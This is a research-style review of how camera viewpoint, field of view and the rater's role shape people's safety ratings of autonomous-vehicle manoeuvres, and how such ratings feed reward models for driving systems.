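Much of the feeling of speed comes from the ground streaming past. *Guiding locomotion in complex, dynamic environments* describes how a moving person can perceive speeds and distances in units of their own eye height. At 15 m/s, with the driver's eyes 1.2 metres above the road, the ground passes at 15 / 1.2 = 12.5 eye-heights per second. For a camera following the car at a height of 60 metres, the rate is only 15 / 60 = 0.25. During the hard stop at the crossing, at 5.6 m/s², the driver's rate drops from 12.5 to zero in 2.7 seconds. The camera's rate drops from 0.25 to zero in the same time, so the stop looks much less violent from above.

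Whether the camera follows the AV or stays fixed to the road also affects how easily viewers can judge speed. With a fixed camera, the ground is still and each car crosses the picture at its own speed, so the viewer has to compare two movements to see how fast a gap is closing. With a camera that follows the AV, the AV stays centred and other cars move at their speed relative to it. The closing speed is easy to see, but only the sliding road shows how fast everyone is travelling. In this view, two cars 6 metres apart look almost the same at 3 m/s as at 30 m/s, though the car behind would cover the gap in 2 seconds at the lower speed and 0.2 seconds at the higher one.

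Field of view also affects judged speed. Ground near the edge of a forward view streams past faster than ground near the centre. *Does gaze direction influence cycling effort?* (2025) summarises experiments in which people judged speed to be lower when the outer part of the view was missing and higher when the centre was missing. In one driving simulator, people drove more slowly with a wider view, presumably because they felt they were moving faster.

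Shrinking the whole picture has a different effect from cropping it. In *An investigation of perceived vehicle speed from a driver's perspective* (2017), Wu, Yu and colleagues asked 30 people to estimate the speed of a car in 192 five-second clips, shown on a large television at four sizes. At full size, where the picture filled as much of the view as the real road would have, people underestimated the speed by 4.6 mph on average. At 38% of that size, the error was 0.8 mph. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because people are more used to small moving pictures than to life-size ones. Some experienced drivers said they used the dashed lane markings to judge speed, which a viewer can also do from above. Someone watching from overhead might therefore estimate a car's speed well without any sensation of moving fast.

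Even small changes in camera height can affect judgements. Bernhard, Oberfeld and Hecht (2022), in *Rear-view perception in driving*, showed 30 people 1.5-second videos of a car approaching from behind, as seen by a camera replacing a wing mirror. People judged whether they could have pulled out without a crash. With the camera at the usual height of 1.2 metres, they accepted a gap of 3.44 seconds half the time. Lowering the camera to 0.5 metres lengthened that gap by about half a second, and raising it to 1.9 metres shortened it by about 0.2 seconds. In a second experiment, 31 other people judged that the car was farther away and would arrive later when the camera was high, but their speed estimates hardly changed.

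Bernhard and colleagues had expected the opposite, because earlier research mostly found that distances look shorter from higher up. Objects beside the road may have helped people judge distance in the study's videos. The result is a reason not to assume that a higher camera affects people's caution in the same way in every scene. It is also no basis for predicting what happens at 60 metres, where the viewer looks down on the road instead of along it.

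### Gaps, hidden road users and plans

The view from above makes some judgements easier. For a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres up, the stretch of road between 30 and 40 metres ahead takes up a strip about 0.6 degrees high. For the camera 60 metres up, 10 metres of road directly below span about 9.5 degrees, and a metre along the road looks as long as a metre across it. A viewer can compare the gaps in front of and behind a merging car at a glance, while the driver has to combine a squashed view ahead with the view in the mirror.

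The other advantage is that road users don't hide each other. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019), which contains drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four German junctions, gives this as one reason for filming from above. It adds that the recorded positions are accurate and that people on the ground usually don't notice a drone at up to 100 metres, so they behave naturally. But the camera loses information about height, and a standing pedestrian covers only about 10 by 10 pixels. A viewer can see where she is but probably not where she is looking, which a driver might use to guess whether she will step out.

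A car's plans are also easier to read from above. Reinhardt and Bengler point out that an observer can see the whole path of a straight movement only from above or from the side. A top-down display can also draw the path that a car intends to take, which nobody on the road could see.

The extra information can make a rating unfair. Suppose a woman walks behind a parked van for two seconds and steps into the road when an AV travelling at 15 m/s is 15 metres away. Braking at 5.6 m/s², the car needs 20 metres to stop, so it cannot stop before reaching her. But a viewer watching from above saw her start walking when the car was 45 metres away and could just have stopped in time by braking gently at 2.5 m/s². This viewer could call the car reckless for missing something that neither a driver nor the car's sensors could have detected. Some blame may still be fair, since a careful driver slows down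 beside a van that could hide someone.

A view from above can also make the car's behavior seem better than it would to a passenger. If the car somehow knew about the woman and braked early, it would look considerate from above, but a passenger would be confused about why it braked.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their video study of perceived risk by leaving out the camera views that cover a driver's blind spots. An overhead display could similarly show only the road users that the driver, or the car's sensors, could detect at that moment.

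Research on training driving programs offers an analogy. Developers often train a program in a simulator to imitate an expert driver that has access to the exact position of every road user. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) limited the expert mostly to what the program's own sensors could detect. It also made the expert brake near visible hazards and slow down at night and in heavy rain. Training on the new examples raised a program's driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on one set of long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a set of short ones. The expert drove no worse after the changes. Because several things changed at once, limiting what the expert could detect may explain only part of the gain. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a program learns poorly from decisions based on information it doesn't have, and ratings made from above could have the same flaw.

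### Why researchers use top-down displays

Researchers use top-down views partly because they take less work to build. A simple traffic simulator can draw cars as rectangles on a grey strip, while a first-person scene also needs buildings, lighting and mirrors. A single overhead picture also shows every car involved, which helps researchers check how two of them interacted.

Drones have also supplied a lot of overhead data. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, recorded 110,000 vehicles on German motorways to help test automated driving. *DRIFT open dataset* (2025) lists several successors, including one from Songdo in South Korea with about a million vehicle paths. Researchers who want people to rate this traffic can show it from above as recorded, but would have to reconstruct the scene to show it from a driver's seat.

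Many AVs also plan on a kind of overhead map. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes planners that combine data from several sensors into one bird's-eye representation, which is efficient and gives every part of the system the same picture of the space around the car. Engineers who work with such maps every day may find it natural to show them to raters too. But the maps suit planners because planners need positions and speeds, not the feeling that a lorry is too close.

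### Training a car on people's choices

The viewpoint matters more when people's ratings help decide how a car drives. In preference learning, people compare two clips and choose the better one, and a program looks for a reward function, a formula for scoring driving, that would explain their choices. A common model is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two clips. If people choose A half the time, the program infers that the rewards are equal. If they choose A 80% of the time, it infers that A's reward is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4.

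In an invented example, an AV passes a cyclist at the same distance in two clips, slowly in one and fast in the other. From the driver's seat, 80% of people call the slow pass safer. From above, people see the same gap in both clips and split evenly. A reward model based on the log-odds of these answers scores the slow pass 1.4 higher for safety with the first-person answers, and no higher with the overhead ones. The engineers then add a reward of 0.5 for getting past sooner. A car trained on the first-person answers still passes slowly, because 1.4 is more than 0.5, but a car trained on the overhead answers passes fast. More overhead raters would not correct this, because their answers would only give a more precise estimate that speed has no effect.

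Early experiments of this kind used simple simulators that draw the road from above. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people compared two paths for a car that shared the road with another, and the reward depended on seven features, including distance to other cars, position in the lane and speed. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), 70 comparisons were enough to learn sensible driving in one scenario. The car's speed was fixed and the program optimised only the steering, so people's weak sense of speed could do little harm. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether people would have taught the car a safe speed.

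*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a later experiment that used people's feedback on clips of junctions and U-turns from Highway, another simulator with an overhead display. It collected feedback on safety separately from feedback on how well the car did its task, which helped the program learn safer driving. Separate feedback keeps a car's speed from making up for dangerous driving, but it can't capture dangers that the raters did not notice.

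Newer projects often combine an overhead map with camera images. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,730 pairs of possible paths through real traffic scenes and trained a model to choose the one a person would prefer. The model receives a map centred on the car, with the paths drawn on it, and images from three cameras. Its choice matched the human choice in 76% of test pairs, compared with 41% for a standard rule-based score. But one of the researchers chose the preferred path in every test pair, so the model may have learned one person's taste. The team also left comfort out of its analysis of the rule-based score because people can't judge comfort reliably by looking.

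*DriveJudge* (2026) later filtered the same dataset to remove pairs without a clear human preference, such as those in which both paths were safe and one crept forward while the other stayed still. This is sensible if the paths are equally good. It could also remove pairs whose paths look alike on a map but would feel different to a passenger, for example because one brakes more sharply.

The raters for Waymo's dataset had even more information than an overhead camera provides. Xu and colleagues gave them a map, camera images and the labelled positions of all road users, and let them move forward in time to see what everyone did next. The raters scored three possible paths per scene, starting from 10 and taking off 2 points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A car that slowed for a wobbling cyclist could lose a point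 because the rater knew that the cyclist rode on in a straight line. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by starting each judgement at the first moment when the event was visible in the camera images, but they didn't hide what happened afterwards.

These scores now influence how driving models behave. The rater feedback score compares a model's planned path with the three rated ones and gives it the points of the best match, or fewer if it strays too far. One team that entered Waymo's challenge used the score as a training reward and reached 7.99, while a team that rewarded closeness to the recorded path reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the reward, although the two teams also used different training data. In *VL-DPO* (2026), training a model on only the highest-rated path in each scene raised its average score from 7.08 to 7.86. In October 2026, *How Much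 Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still used the score to compare driving models.

Some developers no longer ask people to compare clips. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes systems in which an AI model that handles images and text generates the preference pairs. This is cheaper, but a model trained on people's overhead judgements could repeat their blind spots on a much larger scale. Another system in the survey builds its pairs from moments when an expert took over from the automation. If that expert is a person sitting in the car, the pairs also reflect what the person could see and feel, but not discomfort too mild to make them take the wheel.

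## Experiments that compare camera viewpoints

The geometry of an overhead camera suggests that closing gaps and high speeds should alarm viewers less than they would from a seat in the car. A few experiments have varied the camera, but most measured how well people controlled a car remotely, not how safe a ride looked to them.

### Rating a simulated car from outside and from the driver's seat

*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test of ratings. Developers often test driving software in simulation with an automatic rule that fails any car that leaves its lane, and the team wanted to know whether people agree with that rule.

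Fifty people, 37 of them from computer science, watched AVs in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and then CARLA. In each simulator, they watched the car from outside on a monitor, then from outside in a virtual-reality headset, and finally from the driver's seat in the headset. Each view included a warm-up, a drive without obstacles and a drive with obstacles such as speed bumps, barriers or other vehicles. After each drive except the warm-up, participants rated the safety of the scenario from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

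The ratings depended mostly on what the car did. People gave lower ratings when the car left its lane, and lower still when there were also obstacles (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶). When the car stayed in its lane, obstacles made no significant difference (p = 0.06). Many comments on the low-rated drives mention the car hitting something, so collisions probably explain much of the effect.

The team also reports an effect size that is easier to compare across conditions, the probability that a randomly chosen rating from one group is higher than one from another. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no difference. The probability that a drive without obstacles was rated higher than a drive with them was 0.71 among drives that left the lane and 0.56 among drives that stayed in it.

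For headset against monitor, the figure was 47%, with the headset ratings slightly lower (p = 0.16). With about 400 headset ratings and 200 monitor ratings, the 95% interval is roughly 42% to 52%. The headset therefore mattered much less than the obstacles did. But the headset ratings combine the outside view with the driver's seat, so this result doesn't compare viewpoints. If the headset raised ratings a little and the driver's seat lowered them, the two effects could cancel out.

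The comparison that matters here is between the outside view and the driver's seat, both in the headset. The appendix has no such test. It only compares drives with and without obstacles within each view:

| View | Chance that a rating without obstacles beats one with obstacles |
|---|---|
| Monitor, outside the car | 66% |
| Headset, outside the car | 65% |
| Headset, driver's seat | 71% |

If watching from outside dulled people's sense of danger, obstacles should lower ratings less in the outside views. The figures fit this prediction, but the gap between 65% and 71% is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The table also can't show whether people in the driver's seat gave higher or lower ratings overall.

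Birchler and colleagues used a test that treats all ratings as independent, although each person rated every view. Comparing each person's outside ratings with their own ratings from the driver's seat would be more sensitive, and the data are public, so this analysis is still possible.

Such an analysis could not correct for the order of the conditions, which was the same for everyone. Participants always reached the driver's seat last of the three views, so a difference between the views could come from the camera or from what people had already watched the car do. One participant noted from the driver's seat in CARLA that the car hit the kerb at the roundabout, as it had in the two earlier scenarios. Seeing this repeatedly could make people expect a crash and feel less safe, or it could make them stop caring about a harmless bump, so the direction of the bias is unknown. The drive with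 obstacles also always came after the drive without them, but the effect of the obstacles is large and the participants' comments explain it well.

The car also drove differently from run to run. The same road without obstacles counted as a pass for some participants and a fail for others, so people were not always rating the same event from different viewpoints.

Some comments suggest that the view from the driver's seat can hide danger too. In CARLA, several people with this view heard the car hit something at the roundabout but could not see what had happened. One felt "pretty safe until something crashed on the back of the car". An outside view would have shown the wheel going over the kerb. The view from the seat may make speed more alarming and a clipped kerb less alarming, so the two views could produce the same average rating for different reasons.

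At the end of the CARLA session, participants could also change the car's speed with a keyboard while it steered itself. They rated these drives as safer than the earlier ones from the driver's seat (p = 0.013, effect size 60%). Control may well make people feel safer, but these drives always came last, so part of the gain could come from knowing the route. One participant wrote, "I knew where the pain points are", and used that knowledge to correct the car. The effect of obstacles was almost the same with control (63%) as without it (64%), although Birchler and colleagues conclude that obstacles caused more discomfort when people had control.

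### Approving a turn through three cameras

Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, avoided order effects by varying the order of conditions between participants. The 37 participants acted as remote assistants, who help an AV with a decision but don't steer it. A driverless shuttle had stopped at a city junction where the traffic lights had failed. Participants watched oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians on a large monitor and pressed a button when they thought the shuttle could safely turn left.

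The first-person camera was 3.2 metres above the road. The third-person camera was 7 metres up and 12 metres behind the front of the shuttle, and the bird's-eye camera looked straight down from 30 metres. Each person used all three cameras with and without fog, and with and without highlighting, which drew boxes around the relevant road users. Everyone did each of these twelve conditions twice.

Averaged over fog and highlighting, the camera had little effect. People decided faster with the bird's-eye view (23.8 seconds) than with the third-person view (26.9 seconds, p = 0.021), but the difference is small compared with the standard deviation between trials, which was about 15 seconds. Part of that variation came from the traffic, because between 5 and 12 cars per lane passed before each gap. The camera had no significant effect on the distance to the nearest oncoming car (p = 0.58), collisions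 (p = 0.06), mental workload (p = 0.37) or self-rated situation awareness (p = 0.25), which is a person's grasp of what is around them and what will happen next.

These averages hide a large effect in fog:

| Fog condition | First-person | Third-person | Bird's-eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting: distance to nearest oncoming car | 18.6 m | 15.4 m | 22.5 m |
| No highlighting: collision score | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
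| No highlighting: situation awareness (−14 to 46) | 12.0 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Highlighting: distance to nearest oncoming car | 27.1 m | 26.6 m | 25.3 m |
| Highlighting: collision score | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Highlighting: situation awareness (−14 to 46) | 22.4 | 24.9 | 24.4 |

The team defines the collision score as the percentage of trials with a collision, but some scores reach 1.5, so it is probably closer to the number of collisions per trial. At 40 km/h, an oncoming car covers 15.4 metres in 1.4 seconds and 22.5 metres in 2 seconds, so the camera made a considerable difference to how much room people left without highlighting, but hardly any with it.

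It is less certain which of the raised cameras did badly. In the results it was the third-person one, but in their discussion Schrank and colleagues warn against the bird's-eye view because it was associated with lower performance and situation awareness. Their table of camera settings also appears to swap the labels of the two views, since it gives the bird's-eye camera a height of 7 metres and a tilt of 30 degrees. The mistake may be only in the table and the discussion. If the labels in the results are also wrong, the overhead view had the most collisions in fog.

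Either camera could plausibly have been the worst. Visibility in the fog was 25 metres, so a camera 12 metres behind the front of the shuttle could show only about 13 metres beyond it. A camera 30 metres up would have been too high to show the road well, unless the fog thinned with height. The most likely explanation for either result is that people couldn't see the other cars, which has little to do with feeling detached from them.

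Fog and highlighting had clearer effects than the camera viewpoint did. Fog raised the average mental workload from 10.5 to 15.0 on a 21-point scale, and highlighting lowered it from 14.1 to 11.4. Highlighting also lengthened the average decision from 23.5 to 28.3 seconds, perhaps because people who could see more road users waited for a better gap.

Schrank and colleagues conclude that the perspective does not seem to matter as long as the relevant objects are visible. Their data fit this conclusion, but it is slightly too strong because they ran no equivalence test. Participants also did not rate how safe the turn felt. They could approve a risky turn without consequences, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have done so.

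### Remote driving from higher cameras

Remote drivers steer the car, so a poor view can cause crashes directly. Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham (2024), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, compared a camera at a driver's eye height (1.4 metres) with a roof camera (2 metres) tilted slightly downwards. In a simulator with three monitors, 148 students drove a city route of about a kilometre with each camera. The route had twelve tasks, including turns, overtaking and pedestrians crossing. Half the students started with the eye-height camera and half with the roof camera.

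They finished in 213 seconds on average with the roof camera, compared with 246 from the driver's position, and were significantly faster on eight of the twelve tasks. They also reported slightly lower mental demand and frustration with the roof camera, by less than half a point on a nine-point scale.

There were 20 collisions with the roof camera and 19 with the driver's view. The team estimates that the roof camera raised collision risk by 8%, with a 95% interval from 43% lower to 104% higher. The collision data are therefore too imprecise to support its conclusion that the roof camera did not compromise safety, since the true risk could be twice as high. The braking data are somewhat more reassuring. Across the whole route, hard braking and hard steering were about equally common with both cameras. With the roof camera, people braked a little less sharply for one of the pedestrians (2.9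 m/s² against 3.2), but they braked or steered harder in five of the eight turns, probably because they took them faster.

It is unclear why people drove faster. The roof camera showed more of the kerb and part of the car's front, which probably made it easier to judge the turns. Musicant and colleagues also suggest that a higher camera may make people underestimate their speed or feel more confident. In that case, the shorter times would be a sign that the road looked safer than it was. The practice session may also have favoured the roof camera. Everyone practised only with that view because the team reasoned that the students already knew what a driver sees.

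The cameras differed in height by only 60 centimetres and both looked along the road, so we can infer little from the results about a camera looking straight down.

No one viewpoint was best across the six earlier papers that Musicant and colleagues summarise. Lamb and Hollands (2005) had 12 people steer a simulated tank past enemies. People finished fastest with the view from the tank, stayed out of the enemy's sight better with a camera that followed behind it, and recognised the terrain best afterwards if they had used a detached three-dimensional view. Pazuchanics (2006) found that 24 people drove unmanned ground vehicles through obstacle courses faster in third-person view, with no significant difference in collisions. Saakes and colleagues (2013) had 17 people drive a robot through a maze to look for toy victims. They had fewer collisions and found more victims with a camera on a pole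 or a drone than with one at the rear of the robot, but only the pole camera made them faster.

Van Erp and Padmos (2003) tested eight drivers with a camera at two heights on the roof of a real car. Drivers steered better with the higher camera when the field of view was wide and with the lower camera when it was narrow. They also stopped closer to a line with the higher camera. A matching simulator experiment showed no significant effect on speed or distance judgements, but with eight people, it would probably have detected only a very large effect.

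The remaining two papers concern cameras that replace car mirrors. In Bernhard and Hecht (2021), a camera's height changed how far away a following car seemed, but the effect disappeared once people could see the back of their own car in the picture. This suggests that showing viewers their own car, as top-down displays do, may keep judgements of distance accurate, but it does not do the same for judgements of speed, which the overhead view is more likely to distort.

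### Adding an overhead picture to the camera view

*Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving* (Boker and Lanir, 2023) compared a normal frontal view with two layouts that added a bird's-eye view. The added view did not improve situation awareness, and in some cases it made important features of the surroundings harder to notice. Participants watched the scenes but didn't drive.

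*Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) reported a more favourable result when people did drive. Eighteen people, mostly students, remotely drove a real car-sized vehicle around a course of cones in a car park. They used ordinary cameras, a picture built from laser scans and viewed from 7 metres above the vehicle, or the front camera combined with a top-down laser picture. The team calls both laser pictures bird's-eye views, but the one used alone was tilted only 30 degrees downwards and is closer to a third-person view.

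| Display | Usability (0–100) | Workload (0–100) | Time | Collisions | Distance from stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 64.7 | 42.7 | 149 s | 1.53 | 45 cm |
| Laser picture only | 51.1 | 48.0 | 168 s | 1.88 | 28 cm |
| Front camera and top-down laser picture | 77.9 | 34.6 | 144 s | 1.65 | 27 cm |

Drivers clearly preferred the combination of cameras and laser picture. They were significantly faster with it than with the laser picture alone, but they were not significantly faster than with the cameras alone, nor did they find it significantly less demanding. Kuczma and colleagues write that the combined display maximises safety margins, but drivers had slightly more collisions with it than with the cameras alone, and none of the differences in collisions was significant. The better stopping distances are a more plausible benefit, because a gap in front of the bumper is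 easy to see from above.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an overhead picture could distract someone looking for a pedestrian and still help someone parking. Neither team asked how safe the vehicle's driving felt.

### Why better performance does not settle the question

A remote driver could perform better from above and still underrate danger there. Suppose a driver passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare in both views, but rates the pass 4 out of 10 for safety from the driver's seat and 8 from above. A performance measure would show no difference. A driver in fog might also leave a larger gap because the view makes them nervous, and this would look like better performance.

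There is less evidence about feelings. Pazuchanics found that people were more comfortable operating a remote vehicle in third-person view, but that is not the same as feeling safe inside a vehicle. *Perspective and agency during video gaming influences spatial presence experience* is more relevant to whether a view can make people feel detached. Players felt more strongly located in the game in first-person than in third-person view, whether they were playing or only watching, but being in control had a larger effect than the viewpoint did. Participants in the merging study steered their own car, which should have offset some of the detachment suspected there. Feeling present in a game also doesn't show that a near miss will look more dangerous.

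Other studies have measured perceived risk from a single viewpoint. In *Drive Right* (Qiao, Loeb and colleagues, 2023), 28 people drove through five simulated situations in third-person view, including one with a pedestrian stepping out on a foggy day, and then watched an AV handle the same ones. Their perceived risk of AVs was lower afterwards. The study had no group that watched from the driver's seat, so it can't show whether the raised camera contributed to that. The questions also concerned AVs in general, such as whether people worried about the safety of the technology, so the answers can't show how risky any particular manoeuvre looked.

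None of these experiments had people rate the same AV manoeuvre for safety both from directly above and from a seat in the car. Birchler and colleagues came closest, but they describe their other camera only as an outside view, published no direct comparison, and showed the views in a fixed order. The claims that a top-down view distorts safety judgements and that it does not therefore both rest on geometry and indirect evidence.

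### An experiment that would settle the matter

The experiment would simulate each manoeuvre once, save the positions of all the cars, and render the recording from both cameras, so that the AV does exactly the same thing in both versions. The merges by Bansal and colleagues would be a good starting point, but the set should include some that are clearly dangerous. Gap and speed should vary separately, because speed is harder to see from above than gap. The overhead version should leave out road users that someone in the car couldn't see.

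All participants would have the same screen, sound and instruction, for example to imagine being a passenger in the white car. The instruction matters because the camera can change which party a viewer identifies with. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, most people who saw a dilemma from a pedestrian's or car occupant's viewpoint identified with that party, while those who saw it as an observer split about equally between the two. Overhead viewers without an assigned role might judge the danger to a pedestrian, while viewers shown the scene from a car seat judge the danger to themselves.

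Each participant would rate clips from both views, with half starting from above. To avoid the carry-over in the study by Birchler and colleagues, nobody would see the same manoeuvre twice, so one group would see a given merge from above and another would see it from the seat. Having each person rate both views helps because people differ considerably in how they judge risk. In *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike*, experienced drivers gave clips filmed from a pedestrian's position an average risk score of 4.74, while cyclists gave them 3.99.

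After each clip, participants would rate from 0 to 10 how safe they would have felt in the car and how safely the car drove. The merging study included only the second of these ratings. A question about considerateness would show whether ratings of it change less between viewpoints than ratings of safety do, as the merging study seemed to suggest.

The most important result would be how much ratings from each view fall as the manoeuvres become more dangerous. Suppose people in the seat rate a safe merge 8 and a near miss 3. If overhead viewers give 8.5 and 3.5, the view raises both ratings by half a point but keeps the five-point difference, so engineers can still use it to compare cars. If they give 8.5 and 6.5, the difference shrinks to two points, and the view hides most of the danger. An analysis that compared only the average ratings of the two views would find a difference in both cases,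 but would not show whether overhead viewers had underrated the danger of the near miss relative to the safe merge.

For each participant, the researcher would therefore calculate

D = (safe − near miss, from the seat) − (safe − near miss, from above)

D is 0 in the first example and 3 in the second. The researcher would also decide in advance how large D must be to matter, say 0.5 points, and run an equivalence test against that bound.

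The number of participants depends on how noisy the ratings are. Suppose one person's answers to similar clips have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and people's true values of D have a standard deviation of 1 point. If each person rates four clips of each kind from each view, which makes 16 in total, the measured values of D have a standard deviation of

√(4 × 1.5² / 4 + 1²) ≈ 1.8

If the true average of D is zero, the equivalence test would then need about 110 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the average is within half a point of zero. With only one clip of each kind from each view, it would need about 340. Both numbers are realistic for an online experiment, since He and colleagues collected ratings of simulated motorway events from more than 2,000 people.

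A seat view on a screen only approximates riding in a car, so even if the two views gave the same pattern of ratings, both could be missing fear that people would feel in real traffic. A smaller group could ride through the less dangerous manoeuvres on a test track, which would show which view's ratings came closer to those of people in the car. The near misses, where the two views are most likely to disagree, would have to stay in the simulator.

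## How the rater's role, control and beliefs change the rating

The instruction to imagine being a passenger matters because people in different roles give the same road different ratings. Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, measured this on a 180-kilometre route in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove the route, ten others rode beside a research assistant who drove, and another fourteen sat in a laboratory and watched video clips of the route filmed from the driver's perspective. At 13 places, a tone prompted everyone to give a number from 1 (completely at ease) to 10 (in immediate danger of a serious accident).

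The viewers gave the highest risk ratings and the drivers the lowest (p = 0.021). The passengers' ratings fell in between. They were slightly higher than the drivers', though not quite significantly (p = 0.075), and did not differ significantly from the viewers' (p = 0.698). The viewers' high ratings suggest that watching from a distance did not make everything feel safer.

The gap between viewers and drivers was significant at only four of the 13 places, which Starkey and Charlton describe as straight roads with good forward visibility. On hills, curves and narrow lanes, the three groups did not differ significantly. Drivers and passengers rated these harder stretches as riskier than the four straight ones, while viewers rated both about the same. Starkey and Charlton suggest that video may not convey the feel of a road. But they chose the four places because the groups disagreed there,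 so some of this contrast comes from the selection.

The viewers' higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. Across the 13 places, they correlated at 0.53 with an official score of each road's danger, compared with 0.37 for passengers' ratings and 0.28 for drivers'. With so few places, none of these correlations was significant.

The groups differed in more than their role. The drivers had held a licence for 22.6 years on average and the passengers for 14.1. In He and colleagues' regression for merging cars, that difference alone would lower a rating by about 0.3 points. The drivers chose their own speed, which nobody recorded, so they may have driven some stretches more slowly than the assistant did. The experimenters also asked drivers how safe they felt and viewers how risky the road felt.

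### Photographs, video and the road

An earlier study on the same roads found a similar order. In *What's the Risk?* (Charlton, Starkey and colleagues, 2014), 69 people in a driving simulator watched videos of rural roads while turning a thumbwheel to show how unsafe they felt, then rated still photographs from the videos. Another group drove part of the route, rated it aloud, and later watched a recording of their own drive. The table gives the average risk ratings on the scale from 1 to 10.

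| Comparison | Higher or lower on average | p |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and video of 12 places, same people | 3.74 for photographs, 3.52 for video | 0.003 |
| Video and real driving at 13 places, different people | 4.03 for video, 3.44 for driving | 0.258 |
| Video of one's own drive and the drive itself | 3.41 for video, 3.44 for driving | 0.63 |

The difference between photographs and video was small and varied by place, and everyone saw the photographs last. A bridge and the crest of a hill looked riskier in the photographs, but a narrow road with a wooden rail looked riskier in the video.

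The difference between video and driving was larger but not significant. The test treated the two sets of 13 averages as unrelated, although they came from the same places and correlated at 0.79. Allowing for that correlation gives a p-value of about 0.06. The correlation also supports using video, because it means viewers and drivers mostly agreed on which places were riskier.

The two studies probably do not provide independent evidence that drivers give low ratings, because their drivers are almost certainly the same people, minus one man. Both studies used the same car, route and 13 places. The drivers in the 2014 paper were eight men and six women with an average age of 41.6, and those in the 2020 paper were seven men and six women with an average age of 41.2. The papers therefore compare one small group of drivers with two different groups of viewers.

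### Control or spare attention

One explanation for the drivers' low ratings is the **illusion of control**, a term the psychologist Ellen Langer introduced in 1975. People who control a situation tend to overestimate their chances of a good outcome. *Perceived invulnerability in traffic* distinguishes this from optimism bias, the tendency to believe that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. Optimism bias alone would not explain the differences between roles, because a passenger can be as optimistic as a driver.

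The drivers' sense of control was partly justified, because a driver who is uneasy about a bend can slow down, while a passenger can only ask the driver to.

The other explanation is that Charlton and colleagues' drivers had to steer, watch for traffic and give ratings at once, which may have left them less attention for noticing hazards. In the 2020 study, viewers each mentioned about 40 features of the road when explaining their ratings, while drivers and passengers each mentioned about 22. This difference is weak evidence for the attention explanation, because everyone gave their explanations in the laboratory while watching clips, and the viewers were seeing the clips for the second time. The passengers also mentioned about as few features as the drivers, even though they had no driving to do on the road.

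We cannot tell from the three groups' ratings whether control or spare attention explains the differences, because passengers and viewers both have less control and more spare attention than drivers. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, kept attention constant. They showed 96 drivers the same kind of video and told half to imagine that they were driving and half that they were passengers. Starkey and Charlton report that those who imagined driving chose speeds 9.97 km/h above the speed in the video, while those who imagined being passengers chose speeds 6.32 km/h above it.

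Imagined control was therefore enough to change the speed people chose by about 3.7 km/h. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the following distance they chose, the gaps they accepted or their willingness to overtake. Neither group rated risk, so the speed difference could reflect a preference for a slower ride in someone else's car rather than a difference in how dangerous the road seemed.

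In *Risk, Speed, and Countermeasures on Rural New Zealand Roads* (Charlton and Starkey, 2015), 23 people drove a 50-kilometre loop, and 19 others "drove" a film of it in a simulator whose pedals controlled the film's speed. The two groups' risk ratings did not differ significantly, either on roads with different centre lines (p = 0.254) or on narrow roads, level crossings and a one-lane bridge (p = 0.303). This fits the idea that control lowers risk ratings, as does the finding by Birchler and colleagues that people rated a simulated car as safer when they could change its speed. It also fits the attention explanation, since working the pedals takes attention. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

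*Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves* (Dow, Brennan and Parkinson, 2018) reports a test-track experiment that found the reverse of what an illusion of control would predict. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a minivan. A driver first took them round two curves at a fixed speed, and they pressed a brake pedal if they felt uncomfortable. They then used a pair of gaming pedals to request the highest speed at which they felt comfortable. The driver heard the requests as beeps in an earphone and tried to match the requested speed.

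On the tighter curve, 18 of the 25 people analysed had been comfortable at the fixed speed but chose a lower one for themselves. On the wider curve, only seven did. Dow and colleagues also compared the chosen speeds with those from a 2005 study of 117 passengers who had no pedals. On the tighter curve, 81 km/h made half of those passengers uncomfortable, while the median speed chosen by people with control was 68 km/h.

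The comparison with the 2005 study is weak because the vehicles differed, and the minivan's gearbox lurched at low speeds. The comparison within the experiment avoids that problem, but the two tasks were different. People may need to feel more discomfort to complain about a speed somebody else chose than to ask for a lower one. Dow and colleagues suggest that people also felt more responsible when they chose the speed, and so became more cautious.

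Having control probably lowers people's ratings of risk on ordinary roads, though the evidence comes from small groups and nobody has ruled out that attention contributes. Control may not always make people accept more risk, however. Its effect seems to depend on whether they are rating a road, choosing a speed or deciding whether to object to someone else's choice.

### What this means for people who ride in an AV

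A passenger in a driverless car has no control over it and plenty of time to look around, so the role is closer to that of an ordinary passenger or a viewer than that of a driver.

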